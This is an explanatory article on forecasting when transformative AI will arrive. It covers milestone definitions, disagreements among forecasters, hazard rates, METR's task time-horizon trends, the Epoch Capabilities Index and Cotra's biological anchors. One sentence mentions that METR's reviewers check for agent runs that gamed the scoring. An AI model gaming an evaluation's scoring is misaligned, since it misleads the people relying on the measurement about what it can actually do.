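# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, and planning for a three-year or a longer horizon

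## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date on which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated milestone. The subject matters because of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though many forecasters date narrower events on the way to it, such as the automation of programming. They use trends in what AI systems can do, the computing power used to train them, models of AI speeding up AI research, and expert opinion. Their forecasts can differ by decades and shift by a year or more within a few months. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that regularly publishes forecasts, gave even odds that AI would be able to take over AI research before 2029. By 10 November, he and his co-authors thought it likely to happen in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and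 colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

People want to know when transformative AI will arrive because preparing for it takes time. A doctorate takes about five years, a treaty can take longer, and a safety technique helps only if AI companies adopt it before they build the systems it is for. Someone who expects transformative AI before 2030 has to forgo some preparations that someone who expects it in the 2040s could begin. "Three years" became a common yardstick after December 2024, when Nikola Jurkovic published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a planning guide based on his median estimate that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) was three years away.

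### The milestones

The nearest milestone in common use is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition depends on what the company would prefer, so the milestone can arrive without any layoffs. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by some of the same people, used a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do the best human coder's job on tasks involved in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

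AI research takes both programming and what people in the field call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments deserve the computing power. Fully automating AI research requires both. The AI Futures Project calls this milestone the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

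Some definitions are based on the share of human work AI can do. Jurkovic defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. Other forecasters ask about 99% of fully remote jobs, or 90% of knowledge work. Going from 90% to 99% could take years by itself, because the last few percent could include the hardest work. The reference year matters too. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the ones it does badly, so a test based on whatever jobs existed at the time would keep getting harder to pass. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a higher bar still, because it must be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

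Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whichever abilities produce that effect. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence by ability, as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence usually comes last in these lists, but it could exist in a laboratory before the wider economy has changed much.

Some well-known predictions name an event without defining it precisely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first has to work out what would make that prediction true or false.

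### Disagreement about words and disagreement about AI

Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in each coming year and still forecast very different dates, because they are dating different events. One might say 2028, meaning the Automated Coder, while the other says 2045, meaning an economy that runs mostly on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* lists the events people mean by "timelines", ranging from the first system with some particular capability, through the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, to everybody's death.

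This does less harm if the milestones follow one another closely, but forecasters also dispute whether they will. Jurkovic thinks definitions hardly matter, because once AI automates AI research, almost every version of AGI will follow soon unless there is a catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown. AI 2027 gives numbers for such a cascade. Its median estimate is that humans alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, setting aside a 15% chance that the step takes no time. But superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast, which would cut the four years to under ten months. A reader of Jurkovic's post objected that remote software jobs and AI research overlap less than he supposes, since much research involves complex low-level code that models handled badly. If that objection is right, it matters much more which event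 a date refers to.

For *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka avoided differences in wording by asking three people the same question: when would AI be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote? Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch gave 40. Their answers are still a clear example of forecasters disagreeing widely despite sharing a definition, but they date from the GPT-4 era and should not be read as the three forecasters' current views.

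Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same method. Both asked how much computing power it would take to train AGI and when somebody would have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was a few factors of ten lower, because he gave less weight to comparisons with the human brain and expected that training mostly on short tasks, plus a few long ones, would be enough. Cotra said she had largely come round to this. She still thought that models learned poorly from examples in their prompts and broke too easily under hostile inputs, so companies would need bigger models and more tinkering. In 2023 companies could still scale up by spending more on readily available chips, but within a few years they would need the whole semiconductor supply chain to grow faster. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would more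 likely come after.

Erdil reached his median of 40 years by combining two cases. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that a compute-based model of this type had captured all or most of what mattered, in which case he would end up agreeing with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on the long waits that are normal for a technology nobody has a concrete plan to build. His median was three times as distant as Cotra's because half of the probability followed a distribution centred on 13 years and the other half lay mostly beyond 40, so the total reached 50% only after nearly all of the first half had been counted.

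He also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for things going wrong, and cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law doesn't apply to extrapolating a trend, because nobody looks at decades of steady progress in computer chips and halves the slope to correct for optimism. His reply is reasonable for the trend itself, which already includes past delays. It is weaker for the step from a measured trend to a working replacement for 99% of remote jobs, because the trend data don't cover that step.

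This disagreement is real, because the participants could name evidence that would change their forecasts. All three said that a big improvement in transfer learning (for instance, an AI trained on one kind of video game quickly picking up another) would shorten their timelines substantially. Part of the disagreement may still have been about wording. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to talk about a weaker endpoint than she did, and she doubted that a shared question could completely remove the effect of that difference.

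Forecasts of nearer events show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2025, the contributors to AI 2027 all forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports medians of 2028 from Jurkovic, 2030 from Eli Lifland and 2033 from the forecasting company FutureSearch. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, while Zvi put the chance below 50%, "but not so far under".

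### Reading the numbers

A full forecast is a curve that gives, for each date, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. This cumulative probability can only rise as the dates get later. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which it reaches 10% and 90%. Arrival as early as the 10th percentile or as late as the 90th would be surprising but not extraordinary. Forecasters often call the span between those two dates an 80% interval because it contains 80% of the probability.

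The hazard rate answers another question: if the milestone has not arrived by the start of a year, how likely is it to arrive during that year? Write F(t) for the cumulative probability at the end of year t. The hazard in year t is then

$$h(t) = \frac{F(t) - F(t-1)}{1 - F(t-1)}$$

The simplest curve has the same hazard every year. For a median of three years that constant hazard is about 21%, and the curve looks like this:

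| Year from now | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 13% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 60% |
| 6 | 6% | 75% |
| 10 | 3% | 90% |

A median of three years means a 50% chance that the milestone arrives later than that, and on this curve there is a 25% chance that it takes more than six years. The 10th percentile falls within the first six months and the 90th at ten years. If the milestone has not arrived after three years, that does not prove the forecaster wrong. Zvi points out in *AI #194* that events come later than the median of a well-calibrated forecast half the time, in response to people who plan to call the worriers discredited if 2027 passes quietly.

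The table also shows that the most likely single year (here the first) can come well before the median. Real forecasts have this shape too, because there is a limit to how early AI could arrive but none to how late. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but 2031 in the scenario he finds most likely. Newspapers have confused the two measures. The AI 2027 scenario followed a most likely year, and when its authors published a new model with later dates, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, from January 2026, objects to this comparison but concedes that the old medians had not been shown very prominently. The authors'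 views had changed, but by less than the comparison suggested.

Two points on a forecast's probability curve are enough to work out the average hazard between them, which is the yearly chance that the milestone arrives if it hasn't already. This is often more informative than the median. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That comes to about 24% a year up to 2030 and about 13% a year afterwards, so he expects the milestone soon, but a longer wait if it hasn't come by then. One reason for such a decline, according to an author at the AI Futures Project, is that computing power and the human research workforce will grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more of them. Alexander's forecast has a nearly constant hazard of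 close to 6% a year from 2027, since he gives 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

Many published forecasts are conditional. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, assuming no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such forecasts estimate how fast AI could advance without these interruptions. An unconditional forecast also has to allow for pauses, wars and regulation, so its dates will normally be later.

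Even forecasters have mixed up the two kinds of forecast. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its forecasters had not been clear about which kind they were giving. Their supplementary materials implied an adjustment for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. Since August 2026, all their forecasts have assumed that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible, which they think is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

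To get an unconditional probability from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 with no slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2030. The unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, which puts the median after 2030. This calculation is probably too simple, because governments and companies have more reason to step in when AI is advancing quickly. Slowdowns will therefore tend to happen in the futures where transformative AI would otherwise have arrived by 2030. If the chance of a slowdown in those futures were 40%, the unconditional probability would drop to 36%.

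Which forecast to use depends on the decision. People deciding whether to push for a pause need a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive without one. Someone deciding whether to start a five-year project needs an unconditional forecast, which accounts for the chance of a pause, a war or regulation.

### From capability to wide effect

Most of the milestones above concern what an AI could do. Its effects on work, growth and daily life come later, after companies have released it, customers have fitted it into their business and regulators have allowed it. Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than 10. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable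 in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster, and it might eventually do much of the installing and staff training itself. Regulation slows adoption, and accounts for almost all the probability he gives to a gap longer than ten years.

The past few years give reason to allow for some gap between AI capabilities and their real-world impact. In the 2023 exchange, Cotra said that useful products built on language models were then at the level she had pictured for 2021. In February 2026, Jurkovic moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029, saying that his predictions for 2025 had been a little too bullish and that capabilities had translated into less real-world impact than he expected. Kokotajlo conceded to Cotra that products had been slow, but argued that much of the delay comes from making something ordinary consumers can use, a step that a company using AI on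 its own research can skip.

A labour ministry using one of these forecasts to prepare for unemployment should add the diffusion gap to the capability date. The gap is less reassuring for people worried about losing control of AI, since AI research happens inside the companies that build the systems. Alexander's median estimate is 4 years from AGI to AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and 10 years for diffusion. These medians imply that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

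## Extrapolating trends in what AI can do

One way to forecast a capability is to measure it in each new AI system and extend the trend. Forecasters of transformative AI most often extend the trend in time horizons, which are estimated by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Ordinary benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, but tasks can always be longer, so in principle the trend can continue to work that takes people a month or a year.

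### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained computer tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program marks the answers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 study that introduced the method, participants earned bonuses for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two, and a single slow worker doesn't distort the figure much. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times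 and used an expert's figure instead.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, such as a command line, and react to the results. METR posts its estimates on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains that each agent gets six independent runs at every task and that reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

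$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-\beta}$. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the right-hand side equals log 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$.

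That factor can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by a third.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that a graph drawn at that level does not address reliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. This answers Marcus on how fast the horizon grows, but the 99% horizon could still be very short. If the Opus 4.5 curve held at higher success rates, the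 model would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds. Someone forecasting when AI can work unsupervised should therefore start from a much shorter horizon than the 50% one.

People often misread the horizon, so Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a note in January 2026 to clarify its limitations. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. METR's long tasks are meant to be ones like debugging a complex system, where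 each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The trend since 2019

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. In the 2025 study, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, doubling about every seven months.

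METR has since replaced that set of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set and kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time over the whole period is still 196 days. It is 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

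Some of that speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. But growth on the old tasks also sped up in recent years, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

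*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at around 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as about 4 hours.

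On 20 November 2026 METR published a successor with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

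Other task sets also show exponential growth, but the rate depends on the kind of task. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks would take people from how well models do on them, rather than by timing people, and finds a doubling time of about six months. *Think Fast* (2026) tests models on a broader mix of subjects without letting them write out their reasoning first, and finds a doubling time of 373 days.

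### From a trend line to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, the wait until it reaches a chosen length is

$$\text{time to target} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

The dates below start from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a work month of 167 hours and a work year of 2,000 hours. Going from 12 hours to a work month is about a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. Going to a work year is about a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. Multiplying these by the two doubling times gives the first two columns of dates. The last column starts from the faster rate, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

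| Target | Doublings needed | 196 days each | 131 days each | 131 days, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | March 2028 | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | February 2030 | October 2028 | January 2028 |

The dates in the table all start from the same measurement but span almost three years. Raising the target from a work-month to a work-year adds 15 months at the faster constant rate and nearly two years at the slower one. Assuming that growth accelerates brings the work-year date forward by nine months. If all of METR's horizons were too high or too low by a factor of two, the dates would shift by one doubling time, which is a little over four months at the faster rate.

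To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, a forecaster has to decide how long a task an AI must handle, and how reliably, before a company would rather lose its programmers than the AI. No measurement settles that choice. Starting from Mythos Preview's 4 hours at 80% success, the faster rate reaches tasks that take a work year in about mid-2029, some eight months later than the calculation at 50% success. Some forecasters use the time horizon as an input to larger models of AI research, but they still have to choose the required task length. *The Customer Is the Builder* calls its dates extrapolations, "not a forecast of product replacement".

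The forecast also depends on the period used for the fit. If the doubling time stays at the 89 days estimated since 2024, the trend reaches a work year in December 2027, a month earlier than the bent curve that starts from 131 days.

### Curves that bend upwards

On a plot like METR's, a straight line means exponential growth, and a line that bends upwards means growth faster than exponential. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time for *n* doublings is

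$$D \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{n}}{0.1}$$

where *D* is the length of the first one. For 7.4 doublings that is 5.4 times *D*, so the shortening saves the equivalent of two full doublings. However large *n* gets, the total never passes ten times *D*. Starting from 131 days, the curve therefore reaches tasks of every length by September 2029. Taken literally, this is absurd, since nobody could even test a task of a million years.

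A milder version of the idea is plausible. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may take new skills, but anyone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one. If so, later doublings of the time horizon should be easier, and beyond some length the horizon will no longer be a useful measure of ability.

AI 2027 included a curve of this kind, and its record so far is mixed. The curve showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, nearly ten times the 25 minutes that GPT-5 reached in August 2025. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the curve and could not see any model reaching eight times that horizon that year. None did, but Mythos Preview reached 4 hours the following spring, a few months later than the curve showed. Mythos Preview's figure comes from the new set of tasks, which had also raised GPT-5's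 50% estimate by half, so it is not perfectly comparable with GPT-5's 25 minutes.

METR's 2025 study found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date). METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without one, small changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. With later models included, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days overall and every 89 days since 2024. This could mean that growth has been speeding up steadily, or that it switched once, around 2024, to a faster exponential. Both fit the past data, but their forecasts of when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours differ by years. Some of the recent jump may also be noise. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* notes that the 50% and 80% horizons used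 to move together but have recently diverged, as they would if the newest 50% estimates were too high.

Theory offers a reason for exponential growth, though not for a bend. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the AI gets each one wrong with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the longest task the AI completes with probability *q* has about

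$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. With an error rate of 1%, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles it. Since error rates tend to fall by a steady proportion as companies increase computing power exponentially, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes, the horizon should grow exponentially too.

Real agents can catch their own mistakes. If their failure rate fell during a task, each halving of the error rate would more than double the horizon, and the trend line would bend upwards if newer models gained more from this than older ones. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that an agent's failure rate is constant over a task, then concluded in 2026 that it declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows why METR's curves can't establish this. A mix of tasks that are easy and impossible for the agent produces the same gentle slope as a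 failure rate that falls during each task, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two. GPT-5 always passes a third of the tasks and always fails another third, which suggests that differences between tasks explain at least part of the slope.

Some extrapolations have so far proved too slow. Using models released up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reran the tasks within months and found that OpenAI's new model probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she had found her January 2026 forecasts for software "much too conservative" within weeks.

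### Few long tasks and wide error bars

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has insisted that "extremely noisy" is meant literally. In the worked example, starting from 5 hours instead of 12 moves the work-year date at the faster rate to March 2029, and starting from 66 hours moves it to November 2027.

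The usual reply is that a trend can be more certain than any one point on it because it rests on many models. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's analysis treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

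An error that affects all tasks equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR's figure.

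This is a good defence of the past trend, but it is much weaker for the period since May 2026, because the older suite cannot reliably measure models above 16 hours. The worked example's dates all fall in that range.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, come with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which says that agents never have to deal with other agents, few tasks require them to conserve a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", or how much they share the awkward features of real work. On the messier half, no model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks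 this should have been the headline result. He also says that the sample of people METR timed was very small and biased.

METR concedes much of this. It says on its own page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several factors of ten. It replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. The reanalysis above suggests that timing an unrepresentative group of people would change the level of the trend much more than its slope, unless the bias grew with the length of the task. Witkin's 30% is a fair reason for caution about the level, but it describes models from early 2025 and before, and is little evidence of how fast newer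 ones improve on messy work.

A March 2026 study in METR's collection found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Counting such rejections as failures could make measured time horizons much shorter. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent would have to pass every test to reach 50% acceptance, so it would have practically no 50% time horizon. METR concludes more narrowly that benchmark scores can overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". The agents in the study could not revise their work in response to reviewers' comments, as human programmers normally would.

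Naam uses data from inside AI companies to compare benchmarks with real work more directly. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag the benchmarks by five doublings, delaying every date by about 22 months at the faster rate. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would matter more, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If so, the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong one for forecasting real work.

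At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures look closer to METR's trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months, roughly in line with METR's slower rate or better. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Overall, agents' performance on real work seems to be following a similar trend from a much lower starting point, and is furthest behind at high reliability.

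### Whether capability has a scale

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis argues that benchmark scores can rank AI systems but can't measure how far apart they are. Better data would not remove this objection. A small difference in score might reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse, so questions such as whether progress is speeding up have no answer until somebody finds a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability.

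The error-rate formula above illustrates his point. If three successive AI systems succeed on each step 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% of the time, progress seems to be levelling off. The same three systems have 50% horizons of 69, 138 and 277 steps, which looks like unstoppable exponential growth.

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern when they estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that growth has been exponential. Their result is a reason not to read too much into the progress from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon to the half-hour horizons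 of late 2024. It also makes the growth since then more impressive, because horizons have doubled at least as fast even though each doubling is now harder.

A forecaster can partly answer Lewis. Predicting when AI will manage a month-long task requires knowing what a month-long task is, but not how much "ability" it represents. But extending the trend assumes that it will stay straight, and whether a trend is straight depends on the scale. Measuring tasks by the time they take people is practical because the trend has been close to straight on that scale for seven years. This is evidence that it will continue for the next few doublings, but weaker evidence that it will continue through the seventh.

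### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it depends less on software tasks. It uses item-response theory, the statistics behind exams in which different students sit different papers. Each AI system *m* has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

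$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A fitting program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all known scores at once. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared through other systems that share tests with both, and harder benchmarks can be added as systems near the maximum score on old ones. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that the result is harder to interpret. Ten ECI points do not correspond to any amount of work, and the scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary.

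According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a gain of about five ECI points among the models METR has tested. At that rate, a 196-day doubling time corresponds to about 9 points a year, and a 131-day doubling time to about 14. Epoch's December 2025 analysis found a similar acceleration, with the best ECI score rising almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's choice of tasks therefore does not fully explain the faster trend since 2024. However, the two measures are not fully independent, because the companies' heavy investment in coding and mathematics raises both.

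It is less clear whether the pace has increased again in 2026. Marcus cites a graph by Naam in which Mythos Preview, which looked dramatic on METR's plot, sits close to the existing ECI trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos with no change of rate. He thinks the further acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Their scores on the company's own version of the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

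Forecasters have started using these indexes to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The five-point rule comes from models whose 80% horizons were about 4 hours or less, so applying it to the newest models assumes that it still holds at longer horizons, where nobody has checked it.

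## Projecting from computing power

Another way to forecast transformative AI is to estimate how much computation it would take to train and when somebody will be able to afford that much, as Kokotajlo and Cotra did in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already used computing power to predict in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both arrived at the late 2020s. All three based their dates on how many operations per second a brain performs. But training an AI takes far more computation than running it, and in 2020 Cotra rebuilt the method around training.

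### The biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when the computation to train a single transformative model would become affordable. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation such as an addition. Nobody knew how many FLOP the training would take, so she started from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much computation it took to produce one.

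Cotra started with the brain's computing speed, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of her report, gives a simple version of the calculation: the brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does roughly one FLOP. Cotra assumed that AI designs were about ten times less efficient than the brain, so her transformative model performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three to four words for a model that reads.

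To get from running the model to training it, she used the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers. She put *P* at about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, which grows almost in proportion to the parameters (α is about 0.8). *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about one example per parameter, the formula gives roughly 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP.

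Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. She split it into short, medium and long horizons, which became three of her six anchors. The others replace part or all of the formula with a biological quantity:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training is comparable to a human's first 32 years | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
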